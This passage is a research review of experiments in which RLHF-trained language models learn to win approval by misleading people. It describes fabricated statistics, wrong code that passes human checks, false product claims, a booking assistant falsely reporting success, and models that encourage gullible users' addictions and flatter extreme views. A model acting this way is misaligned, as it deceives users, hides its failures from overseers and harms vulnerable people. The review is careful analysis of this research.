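A follow-up, *Attractor Inversion* (2026), uses smaller and more interpretable networks to study how such adversaries work. It argues that the adversaries change how people respond to outcomes, as well as steering individual choices. In the game with two squares, the significant changes were in how people responded to getting no reward. This finding rests on models fitted to people's choices. Different sequences of rewards may produce different fitted models even if the people themselves haven't changed, so the result doesn't yet establish a lasting effect. The follow-up also proposes a way to audit systems for reward schedules that covertly steer their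 users.

### The experimenter's purpose and the search's score

The researchers who altered images or trained adversaries all wanted to find out whether they could shift what people saw or chose. They wrote their scoring rules for that purpose, so the intent in these experiments was their own. The programs that altered images only calculated how each pixel affected a score. They had no representation of a person being misled, and would have run the same way if nobody had looked at the results.

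The investment game shows that the method depends little on a hostile purpose. Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method to train another version of the adversary, but scored it on leaving both players with equal earnings, and it narrowed the gap in earnings.

Intent is harder to rule out for the adversaries in these games. In two of the three tasks, the adversary received a summary of the player's history and estimated how each move would affect its total score. Some people would call this planning around the player, which could count as intent under the definition Carroll and colleagues use. The image searches did neither and still shifted people's answers, so a search can find effective stimuli without intent.

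In these experiments, the score directly measured success at steering a person or a model of one, whereas in training a chatbot on approval, any steering would be a side effect. The experiments show that a search can find people's weak points when the score rewards finding them, but not how often a search for approval would find them when good answers also score well.

### From pictures to arguments

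A program that alters an image can adjust more than 150,000 colour values by tiny amounts, using the network to calculate which direction to move each one. A persuasive text has to consist of whole words that make sense together. People also recognize a cat in a picture almost instantly and can't easily inspect how they did it, but they can reread an argument, check its facts, ask a friend or wait until the next day. None of the image or game experiments tested whether the effects last after that kind of reflection.

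A small bias could still matter for training if raters work quickly and often compare answers of similar quality. Suppose an irrelevant feature leads raters to prefer an answer 52% of the time when the answers are otherwise equal. A reward model that learned this preference would, by the usual formula, score answers with the feature about 0.08 points higher. Under the ideal solution to RLHF, this difference would roughly double the feature's odds at a penalty strength of 0.1 and multiply them by about 55 at 0.02. The feature could become very common even though each rater barely responded to it.

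But a feature worth 0.08 points can't make a plainly bad answer beat a good one. The effect would have to outweigh the faults a rater notices, and even then she might change her mind after looking again. Shifting a guess about which omelette looks more like a cat is very far from finding an argument that would override someone's considered judgment. To learn whether such arguments exist, researchers have to test language models on people who have reasons to care about the answer and time to think about it.

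## Experiments on annotator approval and convincing wrong answers

The first experiments with language models studied a mild form of the problem called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In 2022, Perez and colleagues tested models for it with questions written by a language model, and found that larger models tended to be more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues then traced part of the behaviour to people's ratings of answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts that their paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and also analysed existing records of people's preferences. People were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports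 that the records came from the AI company Anthropic, and that optimizing answers against models of such preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement.

Raters' preference for agreement doesn't necessarily make a model more sycophantic in training, because raters also dislike mistakes. The effect depends as much on how easily they can spot an error as on how much they like agreement. Suppose a user has written something false, and raters compare an answer that agrees with him to one that corrects him. In this invented example, raters who miss the mistake choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time, and raters who spot it choose that answer 10% of the time. If one rater in ten spots the mistake, raters choose the agreeable answer in 55% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score it higher. If one in five spots it, the two tendencies cancel. If half spot it, raters choose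 the agreeable answer in only 35% of comparisons, and training makes the model less sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues treat this more generally. They count a model as sycophantic only when it endorses a user's false belief, which excludes errors that come only from ignorance. They prove that a particular measure of bias among raters predicts when the learned reward will favour agreement over correctness. In their computational experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration the team tried. They describe most earlier evidence that RLHF strengthens sycophancy as observational. Chen and colleagues (2025), for example, found models that complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time, but such a figure describes a finished model and doesn't identify which stage of training caused the behaviour.

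Agreeing with a rater is also a fairly crude way to win approval. A rater who knows about sycophancy can watch for it, but she has much less to help her spot a well-argued wrong answer to a hard question.

### Three kinds of reward

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. They distinguish three rewards:

- The oracle reward is what the developer truly wants, such as a correct answer. Experts with unlimited time could establish it, but at too great a cost for routine use.
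- The human reward is the verdict of an individual person with limited time.
- The training reward is the automatic score that RLHF optimizes, usually from a reward model.

They hypothesized that training would raise the training reward without raising the oracle reward much, and that the human reward would also rise because reward models inherit people's weaknesses. The last prediction is the least certain, because a policy can exploit an automatic score in ways that any person would notice. They cite a summarization model that was trained to score well on ROUGE, a measure of overlapping words, and ended up writing barely readable summaries. To fool people, a policy has to find a weakness that the automatic score and people share.

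Wen and colleagues also wanted to avoid what they saw as a flaw in earlier experiments, which had produced misleading models on purpose by telling them to deceive, training them on malicious examples or using rewards "designed to be hacked". Even Sharma and colleagues had used a prompt that explicitly asked for deception in their tests with human subjects. Wen's team called the result intended sophistry. They set out to find unintended sophistry, in which ordinary training makes a model better at convincing people that it is right without making it right more often. Much of the later dispute is about whether their training was ordinary.

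### Passages and programs

The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages that average about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had decided the right answer to each question. Of the four answer options, the team kept the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. The model had to pick one and argue for it.

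The team first trained Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate 531 examples of answers with arguments, then optimized it against one of two reward models. They trained the task-specific reward model on people's verdicts on about 8,500 such arguments. They trained the general one on about 38,700 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two models and say which answered better.

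For the second task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. Each problem comes with 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. The team had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on a pilot study in which people mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. This reward predicted people's verdicts better than actual correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49. It was close to the correlation between one person's verdicts and another's, which was 0.63.

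After training, 35 freelancers judged the arguments, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. None of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The freelancers had three minutes per argument and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it and write tests. Correct verdicts earned more, for example $3 instead of $1.50 for an argument. The team had hired 45 freelancers and 20 students but dropped those who did badly in a trial round, including some who blindly agreed with the model. So these evaluators were probably more careful than most. But few people can read 3,700 words in three minutes, so the freelancers had to skim the passage or search it for the relevant lines.

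### Higher approval without higher accuracy

In all three setups, people approved of the outputs more often after RLHF, although correctness barely rose.

| Setup | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
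| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

For the last column, Wen and colleagues used only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from the trained model failing on a different, trickier set.

Before the model was trained against the task-specific reward model, the freelancers were wrong more than 40% of the time when choosing between two answers. Afterward, they did worse than chance.

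Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, depending on the setup, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The students put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. On the passages, people also became more confident in their mistakes and more often declared a wrong answer correct with 100% confidence.

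The team then repeated the training with the oracle reward, which was given only for a correct choice or a fully working program. This time correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and wrong outputs fooled people much less often than after the original training. So the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the models more convincing. The comparison is cleaner for programs than for passages, because the oracle reward for passages ignored the arguments. Unsurprisingly, those arguments stayed unconvincing, and readers often answered that they were unsure.

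### What the wrong answers looked like

Both versions of the question-answering model made things up, but the version trained with RLHF did so more convincingly. When asked what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, both chose the wrong answer, that publishers would end up with more money. Before RLHF, the model offered some loose reasoning about subscriptions and fees. After RLHF, it presented a quotation about economic research, with authors, dates and sums in the billions. Wen and colleagues describe the quotation as fabricated. A freelancer accepted the answer, commenting that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

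In other cases the trained model quoted real lines from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. This is harder to catch because a reader who checks the quotation will find it in the passage. The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The earlier version sometimes defended one option for several sentences and then switched to the other, and readers noticed.

Wrong programs also became harder to recognize. Before RLHF, an incorrect program typically failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, incorrect programs could pass all three to five tests a student tried. In one case, a student caught the pre-RLHF model's wrong program, which passed 58.3% of the full APPS tests, but approved the RLHF-trained model's wrong program, which passed only 26.8%. The first program had a visible mistake in a separate function, while the second used tangled nested loops that the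 student could check only by running the program.

In general, the trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write. A simpler explanation also fits, in which the model didn't need to predict anything about the students. Training rewarded programs for passing easy tests, and the students happened to write easy tests too, so the programs passed. The result is error exploitation rather than influence on the evaluator, because the students played no part in the training and never judged the same question twice.

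The fabricated statistics are closer to manipulation in the ordinary sense, because they gave a reader a false belief in order to support a conclusion, or at least in a way that training had rewarded. They are still a doubtful case under the definition used by Pepp and her co-authors, as is the hard-to-spot double counting in the bakery plan.

### A reward model without the story

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to extend this experiment but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026 blog track). Using the original code and the general reward model, they reproduced the main pattern on the passages, in which training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that the original team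 had published already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

A model that has read the passage has no reason to do this, so they went through the code. It cut every passage off after a few hundred tokens, which left the policy with roughly the first tenth of an average one. To find out how much this mattered, they gave GPT-4o, a much more capable model, both the full and the shortened passages, and asked whether the shortened version still contained enough to settle the question. For about 86 to 88% of the examples it did not. (GPT-4o itself answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full text, so its opinion is worth something.)

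With 88% of the questions unanswerable, a policy that guessed on those and got all the others right would score 56%. Clues in the wording of the options might raise that slightly. We can learn very little from the finding that RLHF barely improved accuracy on the passages, because there was hardly any accuracy to gain.

The reward model had even less information, since during training it received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage. The task-specific reward model had also been trained on people's verdicts without the passages those verdicts were about. Neither reward model could verify that a quotation was real or that an account of the story was true, but both could still score how plausible an argument sounded.

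An appendix to the original paper lists the inputs of the task-specific reward model without mentioning the passage. But it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, and the policy did get part of it, so a reader could easily take the lists for shorthand. The main text doesn't explain that the reward model wasn't given the passage.

Chandna and colleagues argue that a working company would consider both faults major bugs, since developers who want correct answers make sure that the model and its judge have the material they need. The faults also bias the result toward persuasion, because that is all a policy can learn when it can't find the right answer and its judge can't recognize one.

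### The repaired experiment

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full stories to the policy and the general reward model. Llama 2 couldn't process such long texts, so they switched to Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's prompt to distinguish quotations that occur in the story from those that don't.

In this run, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it went from about 52% to about 50%. A training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%. The training reward also rose, so approval and accuracy improved together in this run. The trained model also stopped giving the same letter every time.

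This result came from several changes made together, so the critics ran an ablation, undoing some of the changes to see which ones mattered. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts but removed the story from the reward model's input and again truncated the story shown to the policy. Accuracy barely rose above chance, as one would expect. But reward hacking, which they define as training reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return.

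The critics' ablation shows that the original result was fragile, because a newer model and some changes to the prompts were enough to remove the pattern even with most of the story missing. But it also contradicts their claim that the hacking in the original was "entirely due" to the missing information, since the hacking disappeared while the information was still missing. The critics did not test whether the newer model or the new prompts made the difference, but they point out that the original result would look fragile either way.

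Their definition of hacking also requires accuracy to fall, which makes it narrower than the claim they were testing. Accuracy fell by only about two percentage points in the original setup, so under this definition a very small difference separates a model that hacks its reward from one that doesn't. Wen and colleagues claimed that approval rises out of proportion to correctness, which can happen without a fall in accuracy. A model that stays at chance while its arguments get smoother could fit that description, but testing this would require showing the arguments to people.

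The critics reran only the automatic part of one of the three setups, with no human evaluators. They argue, reasonably, that hacking the reward model is a precondition for fooling people, but they did not measure whether people were fooled. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, though they see no reason why it would be immune, since it suffered from the same missing stories. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, which was a lot for an academic budget.

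The critics made only small checks on the programming task. The original code cut off the problem statement in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit could reward dense code, which is harder to read, so it may have caused some of the tangled programs that fooled the students. Even so, the critics would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on programs.

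### The original team's reply

Chandna and colleagues posted their critique on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 and included a reply from the original team, which stands by its claim.

On the shortened passages, the reply says truncation is common in popular reinforcement learning software. The largest companies may have the computing power to train on long texts, but many smaller ones do not and could run into the same problem.

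The team says it left the stories out deliberately, to simulate supervision by people who don't have time to check a long article. Earlier experiments with the same passages had also used judges who couldn't read the whole text. The critics had already objected that those judges had help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine, and that the paper never presented the omission as a design choice.

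The third part of the reply concerns intent. The team had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. Its reward models were flawed, but all reward models are, and using a flawed reward should not by itself count as intending bad behaviour. The reply calls intentionality a spectrum and describes the trained models as "model organisms", meaning models built to display a problem so that researchers can study it.

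The point about intent is partly right, since nobody on the team intended, in the usual sense, for its models to fool the freelancers. But the team did not present the paper as a study of model organisms. It said it used a standard RLHF pipeline, and it contrasted its work with experiments whose rewards invite hacking. An experiment whose reward model judges arguments about a story it has never received belongs with those experiments, whatever the team intended.

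Limiting supervision is easier to defend than truncating the policy's text. Raters do approve things they haven't checked, and a reward model trained on their verdicts will learn to do the same, although the freelancers in the study could at least search the passage and the reward model could not. Truncating the policy's text has nothing to do with supervision. People worry most about a model that has the facts when the rater doesn't. In this experiment neither had them, so it can't show whether a model that could have answered correctly would have given a convincing wrong answer instead.

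### When the truth is unavailable or unrewarded

Despite the critique, nobody has shown the human results to be wrong. People who had the passage in front of them and money at stake approved more of the trained models' wrong answers. This supports a claim that theory alone could not establish: training against an automatic judge that scores only plausibility can teach a model to produce arguments that also persuade people, including people who have information the judge lacked.

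The original and repaired results both fit the earlier invented example. The shortened passages resemble its rows with no correct answers available, and the full stories resemble its row with plentiful correct answers and moderate training. The disagreement is about which of these situations real training resembles, and that surely varies with the task. A company that trains a model to answer questions about a document will normally supply the document, but it may have no good way to check advice on a lawsuit or a claim about an unsettled scientific question.

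The experiment is weak evidence about well-built pipelines. Its effect sizes for the passages are probably inflated, and its models were small even for 2024. The programs are better evidence, because most of the problem statements were intact and a correct solution would always have earned the reward. But the reward was a hand-written rule based on two easy tests. The rule imitated one habit of human evaluators very well, but a company that had 34 tests for each problem would use them.

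### False claims with the facts in the prompt

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation that the passages could not, in which the model has the facts and the reward doesn't depend on them. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech that disregards whether it is true, unlike a lie, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to avoid it. Frankfurt's idea is close to Klenk's account of manipulation as indifference to reasons.

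The test takes place in a simulated shop, where a customer wants a product with some feature, such as support for 5G, but can see only the prices. The assistant has a table of the products' features. The test had three versions, each with 1,200 scenarios: the table listed the cheapest product as having the feature, listed it as lacking the feature, or had no entry for the feature. Another language model read the assistant's replies and recorded what they claimed. The main figures are for Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF that rewarded the user's immediate satisfaction.

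| What the table said about the feature | Assistant claimed the product had it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No entry | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The increase was somewhat larger when the table had no entry, 64 points against 56, but the assistant made false claims two times in three even when its prompt contained the correct information. Customers are happy to hear that the cheapest product does what they want, and they give their rating before they have used it.

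The claims also lost most of their connection to the table. Liang and colleagues measured this with Cramér's V, a statistic that runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and it fell from 0.575 to 0.269. They then asked whether the model had become confused about the facts or had merely stopped reporting them. For this they compared its claims with the probability it gave to a statement when they put the same matter to it as a multiple-choice question. They treat this probability as the model's belief and define a "Bullshit Index":

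index = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here p is the probability the model gives to a statement being true, y is 1 if the model claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims the statement is false, and r is the correlation between p and y. An honest model and a consistent liar both score near 0 because what each claims depends on the belief it gives. An index near 1 means the model's claims have little relation to the beliefs it gives.

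According to Liang and colleagues, RLHF left the model's beliefs largely intact but made its claims depend less on them. This is more worrying than ignorance because it suggests that the model could have given the right answer, but it doesn't show that the model intended to deceive. A simple habit of saying yes to customers would be enough to raise the reward, and a model with that habit would also score close to 1, whatever probabilities it gave in the multiple-choice test.

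The same team looked at subtler forms of bullshit, using 2,400 further scenarios with 100 kinds of AI assistant. One is paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, as when an assistant recommends a fund for its strong past returns and leaves out the high risk. They report that RLHF made paltering more frequent and more harmful. These results deserve more caution than the ones from the shop, because a language model did the classifying, and when the team asked people to classify the same kind of text, they agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. The model matched the majority verdict 70 to 90% of the time, and every time when at least 80% of the people agreed.

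The shop experiment avoids the main fault of the experiment with passages, because the policy had the information it needed to tell the truth, at least when the table had an entry. Its limitation is that the reward was the satisfaction of the customer, who had a stake in the answer and liked some answers better than others. A paid annotator comparing two replies about a phone has no such stake, and if she had the table she could see which reply was false. The experiment is therefore better evidence about training on user approval than about training on annotator approval.

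## Experiments on approval from users and audiences

Unlike the customers in the simulated shop, who all wanted to hear the same thing, real users vary in what they want and reveal a good deal about themselves as they talk. Williams and colleagues tested whether training on user feedback would teach a model to behave well with most people and badly with the few who reward bad behaviour.

### Rounds of thumbs up and thumbs down

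Most of their experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful replies. In each round, the model held thousands of conversations with simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another language model, had written the conversations' openings, about 130,000 in all. A third language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The team counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down, and left the rest out of training.

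The training method was Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. It uses single replies marked good or bad, which is how companies usually receive feedback from users, and doesn't need two answers to the same question. The updated model then held the next round of conversations, and this cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

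Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on, even though the model could discover new behaviour only through random variation in its own replies. The replies that scored best often went directly against its safety training, so it might easily never have found them.

### Therapy, bookings, advice and politics

In the therapy setting, simulated users described a temptation such as gambling, drinking or violence, and gave higher ratings to replies that supported it. One was a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards who was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to buy more cards. The trained model told her this was more like a temporary loan and advised her to keep the inventory exact so that nobody would notice.

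In the booking setting, the tool for reserving flights, hotels, restaurants and events always failed, and the user could not see the failure. Users gave low ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of booking (for example, by questioning whether New York was a good idea in that weather), or to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened. The error message also included an instruction not to suggest a booking after a failure, which may have encouraged the model to talk users out of one.

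In the advice setting, users were undecided about trying something risky, such as smoking or skipping their medication. A language model estimated how likely each reply was to make the user go ahead. The team wrote the simulation so that users who went ahead had a good experience, and these users rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The trained model left out the drawbacks, and users took the risk much more often.

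On political questions, the model inferred users' views from how they asked. It was already quite agreeable before training, and afterwards it agreed strongly with even the most extreme opinions.

The therapy and political replies exploit a wish for agreement that the users already had, and the false booking confirmation works like the suppressed error message in the example from Lang and colleagues. Only the advice setting clearly rewards influence in the narrower sense, because the reply changes what the user does, which raises her later ratings. Williams and colleagues call all of it "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person.

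Deeper changes would probably take longer conversations. In exploratory runs, the team optimized over as many as 10 steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attributed this to unstable training, so the theoretical argument that longer horizons reward slower kinds of influence remains untested here.

Three Gemma-2 models from Google, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful, although the team spent less effort tuning their training. A simpler method that trained only on the best conversations gave similar results more slowly and less reliably. So neither Llama nor KTO seems to be the cause.

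### Two users in a hundred

All the users in these first experiments were gameable, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. That assumption is fair for the booking setting, where errors are hidden, but very poor for therapy, where many people would prefer a hard truth. The team therefore reran the therapy setting with a mixture of users. The gameable users had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The others had backgrounds suggesting that they were independent, and they rewarded sound advice.

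Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while still treating everyone else properly. It treated gameable users about as badly when they were a small minority as when they were common. In a post about the work, Williams and colleagues suggest that the number of such users may matter more than their share, just as a language model can learn to talk about Paris without 5% of its training text being about Paris. If they are right, a popular chatbot would be at greater risk than a less popular one with the same mix of users, because 2% of a million rated conversations is 20,000.

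A model can get higher ratings by singling people out, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a gameable user gives an encouraging reply 9 points and a cautious one 3, while everyone else gives them 2 and 8. If 2% of users are gameable, a model that encourages everyone averages 2.14 points, and a model that cautions everyone averages 7.90. A model that encourages only the gameable users averages 8.02. A developer watching average satisfaction would probably miss the gain of 0.12, but in the conversations where the model changes its behaviour the gain is 6 points, which is a strong training signal.

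With these numbers, encouragement has a higher expected reward than the cautious reply only if the model's information makes it more than 50% likely that the user is gameable. Annotators mostly give the model no such information. If 2% of annotators would reward encouragement and the model can't tell which ones, the cautious reply always has the higher expected reward.

A background note describing someone as gullible makes that person easy to identify, so the team also tried removing it. When the user's opening message still made the type of user fairly clear, the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. When the message revealed little, the model struggled to distinguish users from that message alone but had no trouble after two turns. In the hardest version, both kinds of user began with identical openings, and only the rest of the conversation could tell them apart. The trained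 model then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and, because it recognised them imperfectly, in 20% of conversations with users who had never rewarded such behaviour.

### Tests that missed the change

A developer might hope to catch such a model with standard tests. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on published tests for sycophancy, taken from Sharma and colleagues, and on one for toxic language. Scores rose a little for models trained in the therapy and political settings with only gameable users. The booking model's scores did not change, and the advice model came out as less sycophantic than before training. For the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users, the scores were the same as for the original model. (Mixing safety data into the training made models look better on these tests while barely reducing the harm.)

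The tests contain no cues that the user is gullible, so a model that misbehaves only with gullible people can still pass them. When a reader of the team's post asked what would happen if the tests included such cues, the team replied that scores would probably get much worse, but that it had not yet checked. Developers could run tests of this kind at low cost on the notes that a chatbot stores about each user.

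A language model can also check the conversations themselves for harm. GPT-4o-mini detected most of the harm in the therapy and political conversations but often missed it in the booking and advice ones. Outsiders can't run this check, because only the company that trained the model has conversations like those in the training data.

### Users with weaknesses written in

The obvious objection is that no real person took part. The researchers designed some simulated users to reward harmful replies, then found that the model learned to exploit this in training. They acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works and risky choices that always turn out well.

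They reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible conditions, not to estimate how common it is. The 2% result makes this defence much stronger, because it means the behaviour can emerge even if only a small minority of users sometimes reward harmful replies. This is easy to believe, since people like to have their views confirmed, rate advice before they see its consequences, and can't see everything a chatbot does. Testing the idea on real users would have meant repeatedly deploying a model that might encourage someone's addiction, which is hard to justify ethically.

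The team also cited the human study by Wen and colleagues as evidence that real people can be fooled in this way. That support is weaker than it looked in 2024. Micah Carroll, who led the work on user feedback with Marcus Williams, later co-wrote the critique of Wen's experiment.

The reply shows that training will find gameable users if they exist, can be recognized, and reward harm consistently. Of these conditions, consistency is probably the one the simulation most overstates. Its gameable users follow a prompt and rate every response, whereas a real person who likes hearing that one more drink is fine may give a thumbs down the next morning or, more likely, never rate the response at all. Noisier feedback would slow the learning but, with enough users, wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

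### Winning customers, voters and followers

Williams and colleagues chose settings where users rewarded the harmful reply itself. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked at a more ordinary commercial aim. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write product pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that an audience would prefer to a rival version. The models worked from real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles, with instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities.

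One method trained the model to imitate whichever message the majority preferred. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict what each audience member thought of the messages. GPT-4o then checked new messages against the original material. The table gives the share of messages with each problem before training and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
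|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in product pitches | 0.91%, then 1.27% | 2.28%, then 2.60% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69%, then 29.87% | 23.02%, then 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70%, then 7.23% | 5.08%, then 6.41% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60%, then 1.86% | 0.98%, then 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66%, then 4.79% | 7.78%, then 5.53% |

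One pitch for a phone-style protective case for a watch mentioned a "soft and flexible silicone material" that was not in the product's description. A post about a bombing changed the death toll from at least 78 to 80. The audience saw only the messages, not the source material, so an invented detail could make a message more appealing without any penalty.

Nine of the ten rates rose, but most not by much. The test set contained 1,024 products, so Qwen's misrepresentation rose from about 9 pitches to 13. Taken individually, only the increase in Qwen's social media disinformation is clearly too large to be chance, by a rough calculation that treats messages as independent. Llama's social media disinformation fell by more than a quarter, even though its posts won more often.

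The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these two figures come from different methods of training Llama. The method that gained 6.3 points in sales raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%, and the one that raised deceptive marketing by 14% gained 5.9 points in sales.

El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The training had therefore made the descriptions more appealing to people as well as to GPT-4o-mini. False claims can't explain most of the 6.2-point lead over an even split. If 2.6% of the pitches contained one, and every one of those pitches won, they would have added only about 1.3 percentage points to the win rate. Most of the lead must have come from livelier or more specific writing, with a few more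 falsehoods appearing alongside it. Qwen's pitches became slightly less honest with almost no gain in sales.

### More claims and less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments, all with real people. In these experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, for about nine minutes on average. Each person rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, so the persuasion was intended, but they asked for inaccuracy in only one test.

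One method was best-of-N sampling with a reward model, which the team trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. With openly available Llama models, this increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training the same models to imitate the most persuasive past conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and hardly changed persuasion.

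Instructions alone produced a larger drop in accuracy. Of eight persuasion strategies, telling the model to provide facts and evidence persuaded people most. With these instructions, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, down from 78%. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI changed its training between the two versions, but outsiders don't know how, so the comparison can't show whether training on approval was responsible.

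(The accuracy figures come from a language model with access to web search. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample, with a correlation of 0.84.)

Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether the false claims made the models more persuasive. They told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, which made its claims less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all their conditions, more false claims were not associated with more persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. The best explanation is that people respond to the quantity of apparent evidence, and that a model pushed to produce more of it runs short of true things to say. Falsehood would then be a by-product of what persuades people, as it seems to have been in the product pitches.

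Telling the model about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 points on average. This is compatible with the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. Knowing someone's age and party does little to improve an argument about housing policy, but in their experiment, whether a user would reward encouragement or caution determined which reply scored better.

A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), examined whether listeners notice the falsehoods. It compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, and the best won cash prizes. The AI models still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. This advantage disappeared when the team limited a model to messages of about 50 words at human speed, which cut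 its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

Listeners could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' impression that the persuader had lied or invented something. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. None of these models was learning from its listeners' ratings. But if a company trained a model on ratings like these, they would do almost nothing to discourage false claims and would reward the model for making many claims.

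When the team contacted participants again, a median of ten months later, the AI models' average effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A score recorded right after a conversation would therefore mostly reward changes of mind that don't last.

### Traits that accompany good answers

Like falsehoods, other unwanted traits can spread without winning approval themselves. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied how this happens in RLHF. Developers usually collect comparisons between answers written by the model being trained, and each comparison records which answer someone preferred but not why. If the model's better answers also happen to contain an unwanted trait, raters will keep choosing answers with that trait, and training will increase both the quality and the trait.

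To demonstrate this, the researchers built a model with an artificial quirk. When a question contained the words "can you", it gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poorer answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Between two otherwise similar answers, it preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet in 41% of the comparisons produced by its rankings, the chosen answer contained the word and the rejected one did not, while the reverse happened in only 0.1%. People who judged answers in the same way produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%.

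After training on these preferences, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to almost 100%. Best-of-16 sampling raised it from 20% to 60%. The team repeated the best-of-N experiment with nine more worrying traits, and all nine became more common. They included sexism, praise of militarism, promotion of Tesla and a concern for the model's own survival.

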